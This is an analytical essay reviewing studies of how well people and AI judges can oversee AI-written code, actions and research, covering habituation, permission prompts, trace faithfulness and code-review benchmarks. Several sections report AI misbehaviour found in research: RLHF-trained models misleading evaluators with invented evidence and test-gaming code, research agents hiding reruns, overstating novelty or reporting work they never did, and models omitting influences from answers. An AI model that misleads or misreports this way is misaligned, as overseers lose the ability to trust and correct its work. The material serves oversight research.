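The best experiment on this subject is about learning. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at the same time. None of them had used Trio before. Half of them, chosen at random, had a chat assistant that could see their code and write the full solution if asked. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI.

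Anthropic, which ran the trial and sells coding agents, reports that the group with AI scored 50% on average and the group without it scored 67%. The paper gives the difference as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference was not statistically significant. More than half of the participants had been coding for at least seven years, although Anthropic describes them as mostly junior. The group without AI scored higher at every level of experience.

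Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 members of the AI group by how they had used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only conceptual questions | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
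| Asked questions at first, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it debug or check the code repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged 69%, slightly more than the group without AI, and the 12 in the bottom three averaged 33%. These groups are tiny, and programmers who ask conceptual questions might have done well anyway, so the results don't establish that AI does no harm when people ask it to explain things. Only the comparison between the two randomly assigned groups shows the effect of access to the assistant.

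The gap was largest on debugging questions, where participants had to work out what was wrong with a piece of code, and smallest on questions that asked them to read code and say what it does. Reviewers need both skills. Shen and Tamkin suggest that people without AI got better at debugging because they ran into more errors and had to fix them on their own. They also expect the loss to be larger with agents, which require less thought from the user than a chat does, but they did not test this.

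The trial shows that people learn less about a new tool when AI helps them use it, at least over an hour or so. It doesn't show that people lose skills they already have, and the evidence for that is much weaker. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, 28.4% of respondents felt that their skills were eroding. They may be right, but people often judge their own abilities poorly, and widespread claims that AI erodes skills may have influenced their answers.

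Cause and effect are hard to separate in larger studies of behaviour. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming site, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose activity showed stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly, but this link did not hold for those on the rosters of two elite contests. The pattern could mean that ordinary users let AI replace their practice while the best ones use it to practise more. It could also mean that people turn to AI after they stop improving.

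In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, people who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, about 11% fewer than the 3.86 solved by those who had never asked. Here too, the people who asked for help may have been weaker to begin with. There seems to be no similar study of mathematicians or scientists who hand their proofs or analyses to AI.

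*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) concludes that current evidence does not prove that AI is eroding learning at scale. It explains that controlled experiments can measure what people learn, but only for small groups over short periods. Companies' records cover huge numbers of people for years, but they show what people produce with AI, not what they could do without it.

New programmers who delegate most of their work to AI are therefore fairly likely to become weaker reviewers than they could have been, because they will have had less practice at finding out why code fails. Ahmad points out that this leaves the people who most need to verify AI's output least able to do so. So far, there is only anecdotal evidence on whether experienced reviewers get worse when they stop writing code.

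More experienced programmers tend to read code more carefully. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, only 9.7% to 12.9% of respondents in each experience band up to seven years read every line of AI-generated code, compared with 50.0% of those with 8 to 15 years and 53.3% of those with more than 15. Less experienced programmers may become more careful after a few changes they didn't read cause problems. Or the more experienced ones may be careful because they spent years writing code by hand, in which case programmers who start out with AI may never become as careful. A company could find out which by giving the same reviewers changes with planted faults every year and comparing those who still write code with those who mostly supervise agents.

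## Do reviewers become less careful as they approve more AI work?

A reviewer who could understand a change may still not check it carefully. Psychologists studied this problem long before coding agents existed, mostly in people who monitor machines that rarely fail. They distinguish two forms. Habituation occurs when a person pays less attention to a repeated request that has almost always been harmless. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgement or contrary evidence.

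Suppose the agent repairing the invoicing program needs permission to run 60 commands, and the last one would delete the customer table. A habituated developer approves it without reading, while a developer with automation bias reads it, thinks it looks wrong, and approves it anyway because they assume the agent has a reason.

### What the older research predicts

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about process plants and aircraft, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that companies automate a task because the machine does it better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that the machine is doing it well. She cited experiments on vigilance to argue that even a motivated person can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. She added that if a computer decides faster than a person can, using more information, the person can only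 judge whether its decisions seem broadly acceptable.

People also miss things more often when those things are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. They seem to learn to give up sooner when nearly every search finds nothing. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that many such misses disappeared when people could correct their previous answer, so some were slips by people who had got used to pressing "no". A developer who has just approved an irreversible command can't make that correction.

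*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, describes a standard experiment on automation bias, which used a simulated flight task. Some participants had a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. They missed events that the aid failed to announce, and they followed its advice even when fully reliable instruments contradicted it. Participants without the aid did better at monitoring.

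Some loss of attention is reasonable, though. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous and reading a prompt properly takes ten seconds, a developer spends nearly three hours reading for each dangerous command she finds. That is well worth her time if the command would destroy a customer database, but not if the damage would take ten minutes to repair. So a fall in attention does not by itself show that reviewers are doing anything wrong, which makes the evidence on AI-written code hard to interpret.

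### Four hundred reviewers over seven months

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested whether individual reviewers approve more of AI agents' pull requests as they gain experience with them. The researchers used a public dataset of agents' work on GitHub from January to July 2025, which included 11,429 reviews by the 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten such pull requests. They compared each person's early reviews with their late ones.

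| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Only commented | 60.9% | 52.0% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

The number of comments fell by 22%. Comparing the first half of each person's reviews with the second half gives a smaller rise in approvals, from 30.1% to 36.8%. While 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less so. Even the latest reviews ended in approval less than half the time, so "rubber-stamping" would be too strong a word for this.

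The median time between the opening of a pull request and its review also rose, from 3.9 hours to 13.5. That interval includes the time a change spends waiting, so it is weak evidence of how long reviewers spent reading.

Yu and colleagues consider three explanations. Reviewers may have learned from experience that the agents' code was usually good, and rightly approved it more readily. Their backlog may have grown, so that changes waited longer but were eventually approved. Or they may have become habituated, and stopped inspecting the code closely after a long run of good experiences.

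The researchers favour habituation, mainly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most (a correlation of −0.56). They argue that someone whose trust had grown for good reasons would approve more but inspect just as closely. But reviewers mostly comment when they find something to question, so an equally careful reader will comment less on better code. The correlation is also partly automatic, because a review that neither approves nor requests changes has to contain a comment, whereas an approval can be a single click. Anyone who moves from commenting to approving will therefore tend to write fewer comments, however closely they read.

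Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure whether the code got better, and note that the agents received updates during 2025. Their indirect checks do not rule out an improvement. The median pull request did not shrink, but code can improve without getting shorter. In the same repositories, the approval rate for human-written pull requests fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, while the rate for agents' pull requests rose from 30.7% in January to 41.7% in July. This makes it unlikely that reviewers became more lenient in general, but better agents would produce the same divergence.

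The researchers also tried to separate the effect of experience from that of the date. For each reviewer, they predicted approval from both the number of earlier reviews and the date. More approval was associated with more experience for 65% of reviewers and with a later date for 46%. This favours experience as the cause, but experience and date always increase together for any one person, and the median reviewer had only 17 reviews, which is very few for separating their effects.

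Some of the rise could be early suspicion wearing off. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners as they reviewed four Python files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some of it as AI-generated. Participants spent longer looking at the labelled code, up to 60% longer for the more complex pieces, but did not scan it in finer detail. Each person took part in only one session, so the experiment can't show whether the extra attention lasts. If it doesn't, that could explain why agents' pull requests caught up with human ones in the GitHub data, but would less easily explain why they were about ten percentage points ahead by June.

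### The comments did not get worse

If reviewers were losing interest, their comments might become vaguer and more repetitive. In September, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) looked for this in *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, using 10,104 comments from the same set of reviews. They measured vocabulary variety, how unpredictable the mix of words was, how often comments mentioned specific code, and how often they asked a question or called for a change. None of the four measures declined as reviewers gained experience. The average comment had 17.6 words in the earliest tenth and 17.5 in the latest.

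The follow-up again found that approvals rose, but this adds little support because it used the same 400 reviewers. It also found that reviewers wrote fewer comments, but the language in them was as specific as before. This result is new and counts somewhat against habituation. Reviewers may still have read carefully and found less to object to, but they may also have skipped some changes and read others properly.

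Shifts in approval mostly came before shifts in how often comments mentioned specific code. The researchers had expected the language to change first, which would have given managers an early warning. A more sensitive method, which converts each comment into a list of numbers representing its meaning, found that individuals' comments changed over time, but in different directions for different people. Some of that change may have occurred only because they were reviewing different code.

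### Fewer changes go in without any review

In a larger set of GitHub records, by contrast, human review of agents' merged pull requests became more common. Agarwal and colleagues collected the full pull request histories of 2,860 repositories up to February 2026. In mid-2025, more than half of the agents' merged pull requests had received no human review. By February 2026 the share was about 12%, slightly below the share for human-written ones, which had held steady at about 14%. The median project had almost no unreviewed merges in any month, so a minority of projects must account for most of the change.

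Both findings can be true because the studies measured different things. Agarwal and colleagues counted whether anyone reviewed a change, while Yu and colleagues looked at what experienced reviewers did during reviews. The study periods also overlap by only about three months. A project could start requiring a review of every pull request from an AI agent in the autumn while its busiest reviewers became less thorough.

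Reviewers could still catch more faults overall if they review more pull requests but check each one less carefully. Suppose 100 merged pull requests contain one fault each. If people review 50 of them and spot 60% of the faults in those, they catch 30. If they later review 88 but spot only 40%, they catch about 35. Each review would have to become about 43% less effective before the total fell below 30. Comments fell by 22% in the earlier study, but nobody knows how that translates into missed faults.

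It is also unclear what should count as a review. The table shows who took part in reviewing merged pull requests in the average project. (Its first row is higher than 12% because it covers the whole period and gives small projects the same weight as large ones.)

| People who took part in the review | Agents' pull requests | Human pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the person who invoked the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
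| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

If the agent is a tool, the person who invoked it is the author, and only the last two rows count as independent review. That gives 25.4% for agents' pull requests and 48.0% for human ones. If the agent is the author, the person who invoked it is an independent reader, and the agents' figure rises to 65.5%. Depending on who counts as the author, agents' code therefore gets either about half as much independent review as human code or about a third more.

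The better definition depends on the kind of mistake. The employee who asked for the invoice fix did not write the code, so he may well spot a wrong comparison in it. But for missing requirements, he is in the same position as an author checking his own work. If he didn't know that the tax rules require an address, he left it out of his request and will not notice that it is missing from the result.

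### One dangerous command

Permission prompts are a simpler test of habituation than pull requests, because a developer can see dozens in one session and almost all of them are harmless. In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Nothing harmful would run, and the research vendor recorded whether the tester approved.

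Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked the command. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, a second model that checks actions, blocked 89% of the same commands. It blocked 800 that testers had approved and allowed 6 that testers had blocked.

People also blocked fewer dangerous commands later in a session, about 5% after 50 or more prompts compared with about 17% early on, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This fits habituation well, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Testers who click through prompts quickly may reach 50 sooner than those who read each one. If so, the late group would include more people who were careless from the start, and repetition would not explain all of the fall.

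About 83% of testers approved a dangerous command even before they had seen many prompts, so repetition within the session explains only a small part of the failure. They may have brought the habit of approving from earlier work. They may also have thought, correctly, that nothing was at stake. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which 82.2% of the 107 practitioners who answered questions about permissions said they were more likely to grant a request in a controlled or isolated environment. A paid tester in a company's test environment has little reason to protect files that belong to nobody. The rate for developers guarding their own work is therefore probably higher than 13.6%, though it is hard to say by how much.

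Anthropic also had a reason to want this result, since it published the experiment to justify making auto mode the default. It offers some evidence from real sessions too, where actions had consequences that they lacked in the experiment. Among sessions flagged by its safety systems, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users may choose manual approval for riskier work, and percentages of flagged sessions don't show how often harm occurs overall. The direction of the difference seems believable to me only when this evidence is taken together with the experiment, and neither gives a reliable estimate of its size.

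### What a 97% approval rate means

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many approve by reflex. But if one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who rejected only the dangerous ones would approve 99.9%. Users reject 3%, so they are probably also rejecting many harmless actions, perhaps because the agent has misunderstood the task.

The comparison with plans is more informative. Users reject 39% of them, so the same people clearly do push back when they have something to judge. But a plan is also much more likely to deserve rejection. It appears once, in ordinary language, and a user can reject it just because she prefers another approach. A prompt shows a command, often without its consequences. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a file called setup.py, which looks routine but authorises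 whatever code the file contains. A developer could read that prompt carefully and learn almost nothing about the risk.

Many users no longer see the prompts. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of these, the user had set the agent to run without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (a few involved both).

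Developers describe similar behaviour. A third of the practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' permission questions said they had become less careful with requests over time. But 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, which suggests that people save their attention for actions they consider risky. That is sensible if they can recognise a risky action at a glance, but the testers in Anthropic's experiment mostly did not.

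Developers who review code carefully do not seem to be much more careful when approving agents' actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that chance could easily explain. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions this way (70%) than those who did not (43%). This gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which might affect both how many problems they hear about and how freely they approve actions.

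Experienced users may be shifting from approving an agent's actions to interrupting it. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes usage data in which they let Claude Code run without approval prompts more often than new users do, but also interrupt it more, in about 9% of steps rather than 5%. Interrupting works well when an agent is heading in the wrong direction, which 65% of Wu and colleagues' respondents gave as a reason for stepping in. Only 34% mentioned risky or destructive commands, which can finish before anyone reacts.

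### Would people do better if danger were common?

The research on rare targets implies that people should catch a higher proportion of bad requests when such requests are more common. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) provides a rough comparison. People from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Of its 18 actions, 7 went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. The 34 participants who had to approve or block every action blocked 59.6% of these 7, over four times the rate of Anthropic's testers.

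Rarity may explain part of that gap, but the people and tasks were different, and the prompts described each action in plain language. Results from another group in Yan's study also cast doubt on rarity as an explanation. A model approved the safest actions and left only ten for the 44 participants to review, so 7 of every 10 prompts were bad. The participants blocked 53.9%, slightly less than the people who saw all 18. Seeing fewer prompts, with a higher share of bad ones, did not make them more careful, but the session lasted only about eleven minutes, which may be too short for habituation to matter much.

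Nobody seems to have run a similar test on people who check AI-written proofs or research. But the older experiments used pictures and instrument panels rather than code, so the effect probably does not depend on the material. A mathematician who has found no errors in forty proofs from the same model has much the same reason to relax over the next one as a developer who has approved forty harmless commands. Unlike the developer, she can usually reread the proof before anyone relies on it.

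## Can a person follow an AI system's reasoning?

People also ask AI systems for arguments, analyses and whole research papers. Readers can't test an argument by running it, as they can with code, and few arguments come with a formal proof. They generally have to judge the work from what the system supplies: a final answer, usually an explanation, and sometimes a reasoning trace and a tool log. The reasoning trace is the text a model writes while working towards an answer. The tool log lists the commands the system ran and their results.

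### A ten-step argument with one false step

Suppose the invoicing company tests a sterner payment letter. It sends the new letter with 1,000 invoices and the old letter with another 1,000, chosen at random. After 90 days it asks an agent which letter gets customers to pay sooner. The agent's analysis has ten steps:

1. Load the 2,000 invoices.
2. Confirm that the two groups of customers are similar.
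3. Match each invoice to a payment in the bank records.
4. Remove records with no payment date.
5. Count the days from sending to payment.
6. Average them for the new letter, which gives 20 days.
7. Average them for the old letter, which gives 30 days.
8. Confirm that chance is unlikely to explain the difference.
9. Estimate the interest saved when customers pay 10 days sooner.
10. Recommend the new letter for everyone.

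Step 4 is wrong. The records without a payment date belong to customers who still haven't paid, 300 who got the new letter and 50 who got the old one. Counting each of those invoices as 90 days, the minimum possible, gives an average of 41 days for the new letter and 33 for the old, so the company should keep the old letter.

A manager who reads only the summary learns that the new letter works 10 days faster and how much interest it saves. The figures are consistent, so she has no reason to object.

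If she instead checks three steps at random, she has a 30% chance of picking step 4. Removing incomplete records looks like routine tidying, so she might recognise the problem only half the time, which cuts her chance of catching it to 15%. Sampling works well for estimating how many of 10,000 product descriptions contain a typo, because one missed typo does little harm, but one bad step in a chain of reasoning can reverse the conclusion.

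Redoing the work from the original file would almost certainly expose the mistake, because she would have to decide what to do with 350 unpaid invoices. The agent's tidied file no longer contains them, so starting from that file would not expose it. Redoing the work is also the slowest method. A quicker check is to track a number that should stay the same, here the count of invoices. The tool log would show 2,000 going in and 1,650 coming out, but she has to think of looking for that.

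The final answer alone, "use the new letter", gives her almost nothing to check. The explanation lets her follow the argument, but the model selected what to include and may have left out step 4. The trace may not mention the 350 invoices, because a model can do part of its work without writing it down. The tool log is the best evidence of what the agent did, since ordinary software can record the commands as they run. But the log doesn't show that removing unpaid invoices was a mistake, and a real project's log can be far too long to read.

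### Right answers that are hard to check

Training a model to get the right answer can make its work harder to follow. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, showed this at OpenAI by rewarding a model only for correct final answers to grade-school maths problems. Its accuracy rose, but it began solving each problem in several ways, and its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible, even when the answer was right. Contractors had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. They were slower and less accurate with the trained model's solutions than with those it wrote before training, especially on problems the model often got wrong.

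The researchers then tried to train for legibility, meaning that a checker can accept correct solutions without being fooled by similar-looking wrong ones. They set up a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. In each round, the verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using problems with known answers. The prover then writes solutions in either a helpful or a sneaky role. Its reward is highest when it convinces the verifier with a correct solution in the helpful role, or with an incorrect one in the sneaky role. The next verifier trains on solutions from both roles, which makes it harder to fool.

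Contractors also became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful solutions, although the training had used no human opinions. By the end, these solutions were as easy to judge as those from before training, and more of them were correct. They were still less accurate than those of the model trained for correctness alone, a gap that the researchers call a legibility tax. Early sneaky solutions contained several obvious mistakes, while later ones might contain a single wrong equation but otherwise be sound. Contractors caught fewer of the later ones, although that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

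Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a model might avoid the loss of accuracy by reasoning in any form and then writing a separate solution for the reader. The method also needs problems with known answers, which open research questions don't have, and this limit is harder to get around. Training was stable when the verifier had a thousandth of the prover's computing power, but not when it had a ten-thousandth. Poor settings may explain this, or clearer writing may not help a checker that is much less capable than the writer. In the second case, clearer writing could stop helping human readers as models improve.

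### What a trace leaves out

A solution written for the reader may be easy to check without describing how the model reached its answer. Researchers call an explanation or trace faithful if it reflects what influenced the answer. Normally nobody knows what those influences were, so researchers introduce one themselves and check whether the explanation or trace mentions it.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced one of 12 open-weight (publicly downloadable) reasoning models. In 55.4% of them, the model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning trace but not in its answer, and in another 11.8% it acknowledged the hint in neither. A person who read only the answers would therefore see the hint acknowledged in about 33% of cases, and a person who read the traces would see it in about 88%.

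Traces are worth reading, but 88% probably overstates how much they reveal in general. A planted hint is easy for a model to mention, whereas the influence in the invoice example might be a habit of deleting incomplete records, which the model may never mention. The share of hints that models acknowledged only in the trace also varied widely across models and kinds of hint.

Traces may also become less informative. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), whose roughly 40 authors come from competing AI companies, universities and safety organisations, calls the chance to monitor models in this way new and fragile. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) warns that recent models can do more without writing a trace, which already casts doubt on the future of the approach. In its experiments, however, training models specifically to write informative traces made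 their behaviour easier to predict and the traces more faithful. It is unclear whether these gains would survive further training or hold up if a model tried to evade its monitor.

A good trace helps only if the reader interprets it correctly. *Monitorability Is Trainable* distinguishes traces that omit relevant information, traces that present it unclearly, and clear traces from which the monitor still draws the wrong conclusion. Better model training could fix missing or unclear information, but it would not help a tired manager who reads "350 rows removed" and carries on.

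### Answers that convince without being right

Clear writing can even mislead readers if a model has learned to convince people rather than to be right. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training teaches models to do this. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards a model for outputs that people rate highly, usually through a second model that imitates their ratings.

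In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other, 10 students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct and could run their own tests on it. The researchers compared 250 questions per task before and after training, and paid evaluators more for correct judgements.

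| What training rewarded | Outputs approved | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments like those that earlier evaluators of the same task had accepted | up 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Answers like those that chatbot users had preferred | up 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs that passed two simple tests | up 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

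The models barely improved at the tasks themselves. Random guessing would have been wrong 50% of the time, so evaluators in the first row did worse with the model's arguments than they would have by guessing.

After training, the question-answering model supported wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and with subtle errors about cause and effect. The programming model made fewer of the common mistakes that people look for, and its code became harder to read. Its reward approximated human approval, based on a pilot in which evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The model learned to pass such tests without solving the whole problem.

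These evaluators had three minutes, but the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,800 words, which would take most people a quarter of an hour to read. They had to rely on the model's argument. The results are therefore weak evidence about how an expert with plenty of time would do, but they apply quite well to overloaded reviewers. The models were also tiny by current standards, so the size of the effect may be different now.

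### What experts find in AI-written research

Current models can still make weak work look strong without writing anything plainly false. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of GPU time each to invent a better way of training language models. Epoch AI compared their results with a method from a recent human-written paper that neither model had seen. Sol achieved 15% of that method's gain, after an adjustment for how much it slowed training, and Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

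Both models' write-ups made their work look better than it was. Both had repeated nearly identical training runs, and choosing the best of these can make luck look like progress. If such runs score 50 on average with a standard deviation of 2, the best of ten will average about 53 even though the method is no better. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's write-up left them out. Both also presented their methods as newer than they were. A reader needs the transcripts and a good knowledge of earlier papers to discover these problems, because checking the write-up sentence by sentence would reveal very little.

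In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. People who had written the original papers then graded the agents' papers as conference submissions and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, and the researchers found no sign that they had hidden or misrepresented experiments in the final papers. If anything, the agents were too cautious. Their first versions were so hard to read that the researchers asked for a rewrite, and one reviewer still found the result "dense and heavily hedged".

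One of the agents looked for a way to detect when new data differs from the data a model can handle. It tried a few signals from inside the model and, when they failed, concluded that no such signal would work. A quick reader would see many reproducible experiments and a modest negative result. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called the conclusion "a huge leap", since the failure of a few signals is little evidence that the rest would fail. In the other paper, the reviewer David Africa noticed that the agent seemed to have picked its test cases by hand and that one of its measures might be circular.

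AI reviewers that the agents consulted had raised many of the experts' objections, but listed them alongside numerous minor ones. The agents gave them all similar weight and responded by adding caveats. The experts' main contribution was therefore to recognise which flaws were fatal. Doing so may remain difficult for AI for longer than finding errors does. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) reports that the best automated checker of policy papers found 99% of the errors in a benchmark by July 2026, compared with around 30% for the first reasoning models eighteen months earlier.

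Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and the reviewers had already answered the questions in their own way. But a later run with GPT-5.6 Sol had most of the same faults, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance either.

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found more serious problems in a much larger set of papers. Ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers and set conditions that a good follow-up must meet. Nine AI agents each attempted all 15, producing 135 papers. None met every condition, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they reported work the agent had not done or gave numbers that contradicted its records.

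Most of the unsupported numbers seem to have been real numbers used in the wrong place rather than inventions. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) labelled 256 numerical claims from 18 of these papers by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers appeared in the agent's files but came from a different experiment, metric or run. A suspicious reader who searches the files for such a number will usually find it and feel reassured. An automated search for the value likewise accepted 87% to 95% of the misattributed numbers.

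Alfaqeeh and colleagues also wrote a program that checks whether the text around a number points to the right result. When it certified a number, human annotators agreed in 78 of 85 cases. But it certified only about a quarter of the claims, and most of the others were also traceable. A manager could use the program to skip some checks, but would be wrong to treat the numbers it did not certify as false.

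Expert reading is more reliable than any of this, but it is far too slow for the number of papers. Kirgis and colleagues limited themselves to two papers partly because in-depth grading takes an expert days. At two days each, grading the 135 papers would take one expert 270 working days, more than a year. Lee and colleagues instead asked the scientists to write down their conditions in advance and had a model, GPT-6 Astra, do the grading. Astra had also written 15 of the papers, and it passed 11 of them on integrity, more than it passed for any other agent. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues regraded 30 of the papers with a model from another company, the ranking of the agents' makers stayed the same, but twice as many papers passed.

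## Can one model be trusted to check another's answers?

A model judge is usually an ordinary language model given a short instruction. It can read a pull request or a research paper in minutes, so it is tempting to use one when expert readers are too slow. For the invoicing program, the instruction might contain the employee's two-sentence request, the lines the agent changed, and the question "Does this change do what he asked?" The judge returns a yes or no, a score, or a list of comments, and may add an explanation or a proposed fix.

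A judge can err by accepting a faulty change or by rejecting a sound one, which is called a false alarm. Its miss rate is the share of faulty changes it accepts. To measure either kind of error, researchers need changes they already know to be faulty or sound.

That knowledge is hard to get. Jin and Chen (*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, 2026) gave models short programs with a description of what each should do, and found that the models often rejected correct code. They did so more often when also asked for an explanation and a fix. Farrag (*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, 2026) repeated the study in November with six current models and traced much of the problem to errors in the answer key. The released code for testing one set of programs never ran its checks, so it had not confirmed that the programs labeled correct were correct. After a first round of corrections,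 Farrag found defects in 79 more programs.

When asked for an explanation and a fix, the six models rejected 20.3% of the programs originally labeled correct. With corrected labels, the figure was 5.9%, or 3.7% when the models were asked only for a yes or no. They accepted about 1% of the buggy programs. If 10 programs in every 100 were buggy, a model that explains its verdicts would catch nearly all 10 and wrongly reject about five of the other 90. For about nine of the buggy programs, it would also supply a fix that passes the tests.

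These conditions are close to ideal because each program was short and came with a written requirement, and the models have probably seen many of these well-known exercises in training.

### Bugs in real pull requests

In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested AI reviewers on 1,000 past pull requests from 98 open-source projects. Each pull request contained a bug that a person had later confirmed and fixed. In half the cases, a human reviewer had caught the bug before the change was merged; in the other half, it was found only afterwards. Each AI reviewer could explore the whole project but was not told that there was a bug. The researchers counted a bug as caught if it appeared among the AI reviewer's top five comments.

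The best reviewer, running Claude Opus 5, caught 71.9% of the bugs on average, while Claude Opus 4.6, about five months older, caught 47.7%. The best reviewer took about ten minutes and cost about $3 per pull request.

Two other benchmarks give much lower figures. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (March 2026) found that AI reviewers identified about 40% of the issues that human reviewers had raised. Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) used 174 defects that had reached released projects in *CR-Bench-v2*, and the best systems found about a third.

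| Bugs | Reviewer | Share found |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, caught by people before merging | Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% |
| Yang and colleagues, found after merging | Claude Opus 5 | 64.2% |
| Yang and colleagues, found after merging | GPT-5-mini | 33.4% |
| Pereira and colleagues, found after merging | GPT-5-mini | 33.7% |
| Pereira and colleagues, found after merging | Gemini Code Assist | 8.1% |

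Both studies tested GPT-5-mini, and it scored almost the same in each on bugs that people had missed. The benchmarks' results therefore probably differ less than their headline figures suggest, and the rest of the gap comes mostly from better models.

The best argument for model checkers is that the AI reviewer found 64.2% of the bugs, all of which had already got past whatever human review the changes received. Together, people and the best AI reviewer caught 82.1% of the bugs in the study. People were better at spotting code that would be hard to maintain, while the AI reviewers were better at finding severe bugs. A model also doesn't tire over a long session, as Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands showed.

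When Yang and colleagues ran the same kind of test on 800 pull requests from two large private company codebases, performance fell by up to 25.5%. Fewer of the bugs there were visible in the changed lines, but this explained only about a fifth of the gap. The models may also have seen some of the open-source projects, including the later fixes, during training.

There is no equally good figure for false alarms on real pull requests. Claude Opus 5 made about six comments on each one, and those that did not match the known bug may have been valid or false alarms. Pereira and colleagues had models judge whether comments were useful. The models rated 78% of Gemini Code Assist's comments useful, even though the tool found few of the known defects, so judging it by the quality of its comments would overstate how well it works.

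That 78% also depends on the judge. The three judges agreed on which systems were better, but one rated every system's comments as more useful than the other two did. When three developers labelled 60 reviews, a model judge matched their majority label on 71.7% of them, but the developers often disagreed with one another too. Deciding whether a comment names a known bug seems easier. Yang and colleagues checked 40 such decisions by hand and agreed with their model judges almost perfectly.

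When AI reviewers miss a bug, they have usually looked in the right place. In Yang and colleagues' tests, frontier models opened the faulty file 95.6% of the time and commented on it 80.2% of the time, but correctly identified the bug only 56.2% of the time. In one case, every model accepted a faulty condition because the description and a comment in the code both stated what the condition was meant to do, which differed from what it actually did.

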